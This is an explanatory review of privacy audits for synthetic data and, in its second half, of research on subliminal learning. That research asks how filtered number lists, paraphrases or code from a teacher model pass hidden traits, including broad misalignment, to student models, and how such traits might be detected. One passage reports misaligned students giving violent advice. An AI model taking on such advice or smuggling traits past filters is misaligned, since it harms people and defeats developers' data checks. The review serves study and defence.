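All three bounds are above 0.5, so the fine-tuned models did leak personal details. But phantoms were very common. The Finance model produced 271 details of invented people whose records it had never seen. A similar number of the 492 matches with the source half were probably accidental, which leaves about 220 that came from training. An auditor without a holdout would have overestimated the leak by more than a factor of two. When the researchers fine-tuned with differential privacy, the few remaining matches were split about evenly between the halves.

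Rewriting was much better than fine-tuning at removing explicit personal details from two of these collections. The rewritten Finance documents matched 17 details from the source half, compared with 492 for the fine-tuned model, and the rewritten Panorama+ profiles matched one, compared with 356. On Panorama the two methods were about equal, at 37 and 39. However, the attack based on similarity of meaning did better against the rewritten texts on Panorama+, with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.50 against the fine-tuned model's texts. Each rewrite follows one record from beginning to end, while a fine-tuned model blends what it learned from thousands of records. On the other two collections, the attack hardly beat guessing against either method.

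Two of the paper's lower bounds for copied strings from the fine-tuned models are impossible. The formula subtracts an allowance for luck from the number of source matches before dividing, so the bound cannot exceed the share of matches that came from the source half. The paper gives a bound of 0.827 for Finance, where that share was 58% (11,942 of 20,491), and 0.654 for Panorama, where it was 63%. The appendix converts both bounds into estimates of ε, so those estimates are also wrong. The bounds for personal details fit the formula and are enough to establish that the fine-tuned models leaked.

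The audit can also miss leaks. On Panorama+, checking for copied strings or similar meaning did not reveal which records the fine-tuned model had trained on, but the canary method reached an AUC of 0.56. On Panorama, an attacker with access to the model itself reached 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the better of the two attacks on the text. A publisher that rewrites records with a commercial model like Gemini can audit only the output, because it usually has no access to the model's internals and nobody has trained the model on the private records anyway.

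### What the model already knew

In *Breaching Privacy in Real-World Synthetic Data*, Priyanshu and Maurya examined 1,034 financial texts that the vendor Gretel had generated and published. Gretel had used differential privacy when fine-tuning its model on 14,306 company filings with the US securities regulator. They found more than 100 possible names and more than 20 phone numbers in the texts. In several cases, they confirmed that a name, a phone number and an email address belonged to the same real person.

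Maurya and Priyanshu (2025), in *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, treated this as a failure of privacy protection, but the filings are public. The underlying model may have been trained on them, or on websites with the same contact details, before Gretel trained it further. Without a holdout, nobody can tell whether the details came from Gretel's training. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, noting that little is disclosed about what most language models were trained on.

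A random holdout solves this problem. If a model read all the records before the audit began, it should repeat details from both halves about equally often, and the audit will count them as phantoms. Phantoms can still do harm, because the person whose phone number appears will get calls however the model learned it. Amin and colleagues also warn that text which only seems to leak can cause trouble. A publisher should remove any real phone number it finds and use the test to decide whether the generator is at fault.

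Prior knowledge also makes it harder to apply the Google results to private data. All six collections were public, and Gemini's original training may have included parts of them. Phantoms from that training could have hidden some real leaks. But a model may also copy a familiar comment more readily than a hospital letter that was not in its training data, in which case the measured leak would be larger than it would be for private records.

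### Splitting the records

The significance test is valid only if the coin toss decides which records are rewritten and which are held out. Suppose a hospital rewrites its notes from 2024 and uses those from 2025 as the holdout. If the hospital changed its software or started prescribing a new drug in between, the rewritten notes will resemble the 2024 notes more closely than the 2025 notes, even if they reveal nothing about any individual. The test would indicate a leak that does not exist. A holdout left over from an earlier project will work only if somebody chose it at random.

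Panorama has about 40 records for each invented person, but Amin and colleagues split the records rather than the people, and their main test counts only details unique to one record. It therefore leaves out a phone number that appears in ten of someone's posts, even though that number identifies the person just as well as one that appears once. Repeated details may well be the most likely to leak, since they appear more often in the generator's input. The researchers also tried details shared by several records, but there were fewer of these and the bounds became less informative. A publisher would do better to toss the coin once per person and count a detail as rare if only one person has it.

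### Leaks outside the chosen categories

An audit of this kind detects only the details that its software looks for. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list of private details could be complete, because whether something is private depends on the context. The phrase "meant for horses" is innocent in a veterinary catalogue but identifies a patient in Carla's note. The paper concludes that removing specified information may reduce the risk by an unknown amount but can't support a claim that a text preserves privacy.

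*LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives an example of what such a list would miss: a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. The description contains no name or number, but colleagues might recognize the person at once. After texts of this type were masked and rephrased, a small language model rated at least 95% of them as still identifying their subject. The exact rate means little, because there were only 20 texts and the model was given notes on who the subject was. The problem is still real, because removing the relationship would often remove the point of the text.

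Amin and colleagues also did not audit writing style. According to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026), ordinary paraphrasing may preserve an author's style, and hiding it requires rewriting designed for that purpose. Someone who contributed dozens of comments to a collection might be recognisable from the way they argue, even if no single rewritten comment identifies them. An audit could cover this risk if its software extracted stylistic features and compared them by author, with all of an author's texts in the same half.

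## Generators with a differential privacy guarantee

A publisher can use a differentially private generator instead of relying on an audit alone. Such a generator comes with a proof that one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), about half of the leading synthetic data vendors reportedly offer one.

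### Why sampled data inherit the guarantee

Most private generators add noise while a model learns from the source data, not while it produces the synthetic records. The proof therefore covers the trained model, and extends to anything computed from that model alone. Let M be the private training and f the procedure that draws a synthetic file from the trained model. For any set T of files, let S be the set of models from which f produces a file in T. Then

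Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T].

Sampling involves random draws, but the inequality holds for each possible sequence of draws and so also on average. By this result, called the post-processing theorem, a publisher can draw a thousand files from one trained model at the same ε as a single file. Privacy loss adds up only when a procedure reads the source data again, for example to train a second generator.

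The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. If it covers single records and Carla, the vet from the invented clinic, has two case notes, then ε = 1 for each note means ε = 2 for her. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends treating everything a person contributed as one unit, since a bank customer may repeat the same account number in many chats. Even then, protection is weaker for facts that several people mention. If five relatives each discuss one family member's illness, ε for that fact is five times as high.

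### Noisy gradient steps

Software trains a neural network by computing a gradient for each record, which describes how that record would change the model's parameters. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to mask it.

1. The software picks a random batch, giving each of the N source records a probability of B/N of being in it.
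2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every parameter's total, and divides by B.
5. It uses the result to adjust the model slightly, then starts again with a new batch.

A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, combines the cost of all the steps into one ε.

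Suppose C and σ are both 1 and a batch contains 1,000 case notes. If every note pushes a parameter by 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 100, which is far larger than the noise. The painkillers meant for horses appear only in Carla's note, which can contribute at most 1, about the size of the noise. The model therefore learns what the notes have in common and mostly misses details that appear in only one. Small traces of a single note can still accumulate over thousands of steps, so the privacy accounting has to include every step.

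Computing a separate gradient for each record is slow, and the method needs large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* estimates that fine-tuning a language model this way typically requires at least tens of thousands of people or records, depending on which the guarantee protects, so a clinic with 1,000 patients would be too small.

### Noisy counts

For tables, the leading private generators use counts instead of gradients.

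1. The generator selects some small tables of counts, such as patients by town and occupation.
2. It counts the source records in each cell and adds noise.
3. It looks for a joint distribution that fits all the noisy counts as well as possible.
4. It draws synthetic records from that distribution.

Adding one patient changes one cell of each table by 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε (a standard deviation of √2/ε) is enough to make one table ε-private. If the clinic divides a total ε of 1 equally among ten tables, each gets 0.1, and the noise in every cell has a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 1,000 patients treated for alcohol would typically be wrong by about 1%, but the count of vets in Harwick, which is really 1, could come out as 12 or −9.

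The choice of tables matters because relationships that the generator never measured may not survive in the synthetic data. PrivBayes and a similar method called MST use part of ε to find which columns are most closely related. AIM, a more recent method, starts from a list of planned analyses. It repeatedly measures the relevant table that its current model seems to get most wrong, so it uses less of ε on counts it can already predict.

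### Votes on text from a public model

Private evolution generates synthetic text without training a model on the source data. A public language model first writes a batch of candidate texts without access to any source record. Each source record then counts as a vote for the candidate closest to it in meaning, and the software adds noise to the vote totals. It keeps the candidates with the most votes, uses the public model to write variations on them, and repeats the vote.

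A record with one vote changes one total by 1, so the noise works as it does for counts in a table. The publisher can use a commercial model through its ordinary interface, since that model never receives a private text. But voting can only select from the texts the public model writes. If no candidate resembles Carla's note, her vote goes to an ordinary one. A type of note that only a few patients have will also get too few votes to stand out from the noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* rates private fine-tuning as the better source of text for a publisher with enough data and computing power.

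### Google's audit at ε = 10

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B again, this time using DP-SGD with ε set to 10, and generated 100,000 texts from each of the three collections about invented people. The table compares the personal details in those texts that matched one original record in either the source half or the holdout half.

| Source data | Ordinary fine-tuning, source / holdout | DP-SGD, source / holdout |
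|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 / 271 | 15 / 11 |
| Panorama | 39 / 16 | 1 / 2 |
| Panorama+ | 356 / 230 | 0 / 0 |

In the Finance collection, 15 of the 26 matches came from the source half. If matches were equally likely to come from either half, at least 15 would come from the source half about 28% of the time, so this split is not evidence of leakage. Matches with the holdout half, which are all phantoms, also fell, from 271 to 11. The private model probably wrote fewer realistic names and numbers of any kind, which would explain part of the drop in matches.

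The canary method still found a weak but statistically significant signal in one collection, Panorama+, with an AUC of 0.56. However, it reached the same AUC without differential privacy. If the model had memorised the canaries, the noise added for differential privacy should have weakened the signal. A difference between the included and excluded canaries that is unrelated to training may better explain the result.

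Even if real, a leak of this size would be far below the limit set by the proof. In the membership game, an attack on an ε-private generator can reach an AUC of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring the small δ in the approximate definition. An AUC of 0.56 is already possible at ε = 0.24. At ε = 10 the limit is 0.99995, so the proof does not rule out near-certain identification. The low leakage is therefore an empirical result for these attacks on this model and does not follow from the guarantee. The guarantee may be weaker still for Panorama, which has about 40 records per person. If the proof covers single records, as the setup suggests, the limit for a whole person is about ε = 400.

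### How close an attack can get to the limit

DP-SGD is proven to protect against someone who sees every noisy training step, but the Google audit examined only the finished texts, so it is unclear whether the limit is too cautious or the attacks are too weak. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) investigated this for tables. They audited six implementations of three methods from a 2018 NIST competition: PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a generative adversarial network trained with clipped, noisy gradients.

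For each experiment, they ran the generator 10,000 times, with and without a target record. They used 8,000 runs to prepare the attack and 2,000 to measure its error rates, which they converted into a 95% confidence lower bound on the true ε. The table shows results for three programs set to ε = 4.

| Program | Measured ε, synthetic data only | Measured ε, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
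| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN (competition entry) | 0.00 | 3.02 |

An auditor with only the synthetic data would have found no leak in two of these programs. With stronger attacks, the measured values came close to the limit. At ε = 10, the strongest attack on DPWGAN produced a value of 8.31.

These attacks required much more access than a published file provides. The attacker had the trained PrivBayes or MST model, and could tamper with DPWGAN's training. The source data were tiny files built to make the target as visible as possible. The results are therefore of little use for estimating the ordinary risk to a hospital patient. They do show that a failed attack on the synthetic data is poor evidence that a large ε is harmless, because the model can still contain the leak that ε permits.

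### Software that broke its own guarantee

A differential privacy proof applies to an algorithm, and the program a publisher runs may not implement that algorithm correctly. When Stadler and colleagues tested PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1, the theory required a privacy gain of at least 0.89 for everyone. Two of the five outliers among the Texas hospital patients had gains below 0.1. An attack that successful is possible only if the actual ε is at least 2.9.

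Stadler and colleagues then read the code. Both programs needed the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical one, and both took these directly from the source data without adding noise. A patient with an enormous bill therefore widened the range, and a patient with a rare category added it to the values the generator could use. When the researchers supplied the ranges and categories separately, most outliers received the promised protection.

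Annamalai and colleagues found the same fault in four of their six programs, including one from Hazy, where Ganev worked. An attack that counts partial matches detected the fault in all 16 tests of those programs, while an attack that uses the distance to the closest record detected it in only seven. In the other nine tests, the distance attack had an AUC of about 0.5 and the counting attack had an AUC of at least 0.95.

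They then removed this fault from the tests to look for others. The table gives the claimed and measured values.

| Program | Fault | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer 0.1.4) | Too little noise | 1 | 2.03 |
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer 0.1.4) | Too little noise | 2 | 3.92 |
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer, later version) | Probably unprotected steps in preparing the data | 4 | 4.62 |
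| DPWGAN (competition entry) | Length of training depended on the exact number of records | 0.1 | 35.8 |
| DPWGAN (competition entry) | Length of training depended on the exact number of records | 0.4 | 34.9 |

Experts had reviewed the DPWGAN entry for the competition and found nothing wrong. The fault appeared only when Annamalai and colleagues set the batch size to one and ε to a low value. The two figures above 30 come from a conversion that assumes Gaussian noise. A broken program's noise may not be Gaussian, so the figures are best read as a sign that the attack was almost never wrong. Another version of DPWGAN, from the software library Synthcity, reused the same random seed, so its noise was identical in every run and hid nothing.

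Someone reading the code had already spotted the missing noise in DataSynthesizer, but the audit also detected it automatically. The audit measured the error accurately at ε = 1 and 2, underestimated it at 4 and missed it at 10, because 2,000 test runs cannot establish a value that high for this method. Such audits are therefore least able to catch a false claim at the large values of ε that publishers often choose.

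In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public versions of the PATE-GAN generator. PATE-GAN is supposed to divide the source data among several separate networks, which vote on whether a generated record looks real. The generator learns only from the noisy result of the vote. Two versions had no vote, only one network that saw all the data. One of these two also used the wrong Python symbol for a power, which made the noise too small. The researchers found 19 privacy violations across the six versions. All six leaked more than the claimed ε of 1 allows, even on an ordinary medical dataset with an attacker who saw only the synthetic records.

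Two of the six implementations divided the data correctly and overestimated the privacy loss of each step, which errs on the side of caution, but they still leaked heavily. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the leakage may be caused by differences between PATE-GAN's design and privacy analysis and those of the earlier method it builds on. If so, fixing the code would not be enough to stop the leakage.

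Developers were slow to fix the faults. By May 2024, Hazy had added a warning for users whose software reads ranges from the source data, but the latest Synthcity release still contained both of its DPWGAN faults. The developers of the PATE-GAN versions had fixed none of the reported problems by February 2025, eight months after Ganev and colleagues contacted them. Testing is faster. For the programs whose times Annamalai and colleagues list, the 10,000 runs took between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on one server.

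### What the noise costs

The loss of accuracy from differential privacy depends heavily on how much data the generator has. The table adds PrivBayes and a larger sample to Stadler and colleagues' test of how accurately classifiers predict a Texas patient's risk of death.

| Training data | 1,000 source records | 5,000 source records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet, no formal guarantee | 68.0% | 68.9% |
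| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

PrivBayes with an infinite ε is the same method as BayNet, so the difference between the last two rows is the loss caused by the noise. This loss fell from six percentage points to half a point as the source data grew. The noise also distorted simple statistics. The share of patients in the lowest risk category was too high by three points at ε = 10 and by as much as 15.3 points at ε = 0.1.

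Hiding the true ranges distorted BayNet's accommodation charges, and it can reduce accuracy more than the noise does. With the ranges hidden, PrivBayes at ε = 10 produced an average charge that was off by $621,000, when the true average was about $10,000. When it took the ranges from its source data, the error fell to $34,000, but three of the five outliers then had privacy gains of 0.35 or less at every ε tested.

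Small groups lose the most accuracy, because the noise in a count does not shrink with the size of the group. In the clinic example, an error of 14 is about 0.1% of a group of 10,000 people but 140% of a group of ten. Raising the total ε from 1 to 10 would cut the error for the group of ten to 14%, but the guarantee would then be too weak to rule out near-certain identification.

Ganev and colleagues measured this effect on a dataset of card payments, only 0.17% of which are fraudulent. They trained 12 types of classifier on synthetic data with a claimed ε of 1 and tested them on real payments. The original PATE-GAN paper had reported an average AUC of 0.87 for detecting fraud. Four of the six public versions scored between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing, and the other two scored 0.63 and 0.74. These figures overstate the generators' typical performance, because Ganev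 and colleagues followed the original paper in keeping each classifier's best result from 25 synthetic files. Faults in the programs, as well as noise, may have contributed to the low scores.

When Ganev and colleagues gave the original authors' first program the exact numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments in the source data, its score rose from 0.50 to 0.88, back to the published level. But it detected fraud only without the privacy guarantee, because supplying exact counts leaks information that the claimed ε does not cover. This program was also one of the two versions that held no vote and did not track privacy loss.

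### Objections from statistical agencies

The main objection, made by Gillian Raab, is that differentially private files resemble the real data too little for many purposes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* summarises an interview study by Rosenblatt, Howe and colleagues (2024) in which economists, medical researchers and other data experts also worried that noise would lead to false conclusions. Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend testing private synthetic data on real uses and setting clear standards for what people may use it for.

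Synthetic files without a formal guarantee can also produce misleading results, as the SIPP Synthetic Beta often did in Stanley and Totty's comparison. An agency that adopts differential privacy therefore has to ask how much error it adds to what is already there, for the analyses that matter. Any results the agency validates on the confidential file fall outside the guarantee unless it adds noise to those as well.

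An agency also cannot foresee what researchers will want to study. *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests preparing for this by giving the generator a broad list, such as every table that combines three columns. That is practical for a file with ten columns, which has 120 such tables, but a file with 100 columns has 161,700. AIM would measure only the most useful of them, and the accuracy of the rest would depend on how well its model estimated them. The objection seems right for a file with as many columns as the SIPP Synthetic Beta.

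Others doubt that any real attacker knows as much as the proof assumes. The usual reply is that later attackers may be better equipped, which is a strong argument for an ε of 1 but a weak one for an ε of 10 or more. Amin and colleagues note that organisations using large values, most famously the Census Bureau, argue that the noise protects people in practice even when the formal limit means little. They may be right, but the claim is empirical, so an agency has to support it with attacks, as it would for a generator without a proof.

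Before running a generator, agencies correct errors, fill gaps and merge categories, and the privacy proof must account for every such step that uses the confidential records. Stadler and colleagues doubt that most data owners could find a separate source for their ranges and categories, since people usually want to share a dataset because nothing else like it exists. National agencies can do this more easily than hospitals because they publish codebooks and have surveys from earlier years. Protecting whole households is harder than protecting individuals. If up to five members of a household answer a survey and the agency wants to protect them together at ε = 1, a generator that protects single rows has to run at ε = 0.2. Better methods for groups of varying size are still an open research problem.

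For new products at the Census Bureau, the June 2026 ban on noise infusion has overtaken the technical argument, whatever the value of ε.

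## Traits passed to a model through data another model generated

Developers who train one language model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher) usually filter that text first. They remove malformed answers, harmful content and anything off topic, and treat the rest as safe to train on. However, the student may still pick up a property of the teacher that nobody meant to pass on.

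In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass traits to another model through the data it generates, even when that data is filtered. They had a model that favored owls write lists of numbers, and models trained on those lists came to favor owls too. They called the effect subliminal learning.

### From number lists to owls

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code. It runs as follows.

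1. The experimenter gives the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before every request. The owl prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. The teacher receives a few numbers and adds up to ten more. In the reproduction each teacher did this 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
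4. The experimenter fine-tunes the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the owl prompt.
5. The student answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Fine-tuning on numbers might itself change a model's favourite animal, so a second student is trained on numbers from the same teacher model without the owl prompt. Only a difference between the two students is evidence that the teacher's preference for owls passed through the data.

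*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues found similar transfer through code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, broad misalignment. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The team had teachers fine-tuned to be misaligned write number lists, then removed malformed replies and numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the remaining lists still became misaligned. *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* (Hughes, 2026), a news report on the study, takes its title from one model's advice.

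The reproduction supports the animal results but finds the effect uneven. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested preferences for politicians, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. Yet students trained on numbers from teachers that favored dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and the French model Ministral showed almost none, for reasons nobody has yet explained.

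### Why a small step brings the student closer

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, a single small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This holds whatever the subject of the training data, but only if both models start from the same weights.

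1. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to each weight.
2. The student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. This changes its weights by s = ηJᵀJd.
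3. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is d · s = η‖Jd‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the two models already give the same output on that input. This holds whether or not the input mentions owls.

A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this works. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the owl training changed the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.2. If the input (1, 1) represents a request for numbers, the teacher outputs 0.3 and the student outputs 0. With η = 0.1, one training step on the teacher's output raises each of the student's weights by 0.03. If the input (0, 1) represents a question about owls, the teacher outputs 0.2, and the student's output has risen from 0 to 0.03, even though the student trained only on numbers.

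The theorem guarantees that the student's weights move closer to the teacher's overall, but not that every trait transfers. In the same example, the teacher's answer on the input (1, −1) is −0.1, but the student's remains 0 because its two weight changes cancel out. Real students also take thousands of steps on a filtered sample of the teacher's text, so the theorem can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be.

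### Unrelated models

If the student starts from different weights, the change d that gave the teacher its preference for owls has no particular meaning in the student's network. The theorem therefore does not guarantee transfer, but it does not rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and many readers concluded that transfer required a shared starting point.

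Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have released versions that differ in their starting weights, training texts or the order of those texts. They trained students on number lists generated by teachers with a favourite animal. In the table, a run is successful if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

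| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training texts | 37% | 2.5 |
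| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance cannot explain the successes between different models, because the third row has 5,010 and chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the rises in probability are small, and the last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the failures. Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk from number lists without removing it. In one run between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, the probability rose by 61 points.

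The signal may cross between models because part of it is just how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched only those frequencies. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, by shuffling the numbers across a teacher's replies. In some models, the signal evidently lies mostly in how often each number appears, and in others mostly in the order of the numbers.

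Some developers train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Filtering the text helps less here, because the student can learn from the probability of "bear" even when the word never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

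Traits may transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, among other subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that traces of the subject remained in that text after filtering. So some of the transfer may be ordinary learning from content the filter missed.

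### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Gisler and colleagues fixed the meaning in advance to separate it from wording. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, once with a system prompt to love a particular animal and once with no system prompt. Another language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They also removed keywords connected with the animal. Each student model was also GPT-4.1 nano and trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

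In a second version, the sentences insulted the animal the teacher loved. One called dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often the teacher's students named that animal as their favourite than the neutral teacher's students did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
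| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

A dolphin-loving teacher might have softened the insults, so a second model checked for this. In the sample they then checked, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins, 0.3% of those accepted. These seem too few to explain an 18-point rise.

The insults themselves did little to change the student's preferences, however. Students trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults liked dolphins about as much as the original model did (34.4% and 31.8%, respectively). Paraphrasing an insult apparently does not teach a model to agree with it. The experiment therefore shows that hostile content does not block the transfer, but not that the transfer can overcome training that reduces the preference. The large effects also come from only two of the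 five animals, which the researchers chose for the second version because those two had shown the strongest effects in the first.

### LoRA or a steering vector

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the change. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but at rank 8 LoRA trains only 64,000.

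Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning results from LoRA fine-tuning. In one test on Qwen, student models trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher model named wolves in 1.0% of answers at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead (full fine-tuning).

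The effect also depended on the system prompt. The wolf students had trained with Qwen's standard prompt, which includes the model's name. Without that prompt, they named wolves in at most 13.1% of answers at any rank. In tests on cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. The students seem to have attached the trait to a word that appeared in every training example.

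Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of what the student learns. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in one direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as

v = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)],

where h is the model's activation and x runs over many requests for numbers. The owl prompt thus shifts the activations by roughly v whatever the request, and this slightly changes the numbers. A student that imitates those numbers can do so by learning a similar shift, which then also affects its answers about animals.

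Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector v from the teacher's activations but kept the trait prompt, the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. When they added v without a trait prompt, the numbers transmitted it. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of its new preference. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors most changed the original model's answers also tended to transfer best. The vector explains much of the effect but, as the researchers acknowledge, not all of it.

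The vector account also predicts weak transfer between different models, because each model has its own internal directions. Adding the OLMo vector made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

The LoRA and steering-vector explanations are largely compatible. LoRA's small addition to the weights has little room to memorise thousands of number lists, so learning one shift may be the easiest way to fit them. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the LoRA addition alone produced most of the effect. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, or with plain gradient descent, which doesn't adjust the step size separately for each weight as popular optimisers do.

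Tang and colleagues then found transfer under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This refutes the claim that the effect needs LoRA. The earlier failures may reflect the amount of data and the training settings. Both teams used about 10,000 examples per student, and full fine-tuning has far more weights to fit. LoRA does seem to make the effect easier to produce, and Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, so the effect remains a practical concern.

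Egan and colleagues found that students also acquired animal preferences from eight more kinds of text, including lists of names and minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. Each had a control student with a neutral teacher. The strength of the effect again varied. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred to nearly 100% of answers, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. The study did not widen the range of training methods. Every student was Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA, so the results do not resolve Nief and colleagues' objection.

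It may also be an overstatement to call the trait a "preference". In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had acquired cats as a topic more than an attitude towards them. But students named the colour crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. Many experiments use only teachers that love the animal, so their results cannot distinguish between acquiring a topic and acquiring an attitude.

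### Checks for a hidden trait

The checks differ in what they examine and in whether the auditor must already suspect a particular trait.

| Check | What it can detect | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Visible references to a trait | The training text |
| Data attribution | Examples that promote a chosen behaviour | A suspected trait and a trained model |
| STIFLE | A change common to many students of one teacher | Several varied datasets from that teacher |
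| Weight lens | Words that a student's training made more likely | One student's weights and the original model |
| Testing the teacher | Traits that show up in the teacher's own answers | Access to the teacher and the right questions |
| Neutral-teacher comparison | Any tested behaviour that the trait data changed | A second teacher without the trait |

Content filters still help catch explicit references to a trait, but the signal can survive in text that contains none. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from neutral ones, and it reached an AUC of only 0.53. A reader would see nothing unusual in the numbers, as with the membership traces in text from a fine-tuned model. Counting number frequencies might work better for a model like Pythia, where frequencies carry much of the signal.

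**Data attribution** ignores what an example says and estimates its effect on the model. The standard score for a training example z and a test answer q is

score = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient, and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A high score means that training on z should also make q more likely. If q is the answer "dog", an auditor can remove the examples that most promote dogs.

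Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models with three animals each. In a Qwen model with a dog-loving teacher, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced the same preference as training on all of them, so the scores had correctly identified tokens that carried the preference. High and low scores separated the data much less clearly for elephants in the same model. Scores for whole examples were less reliable still, and in an OLMo model they worked only for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

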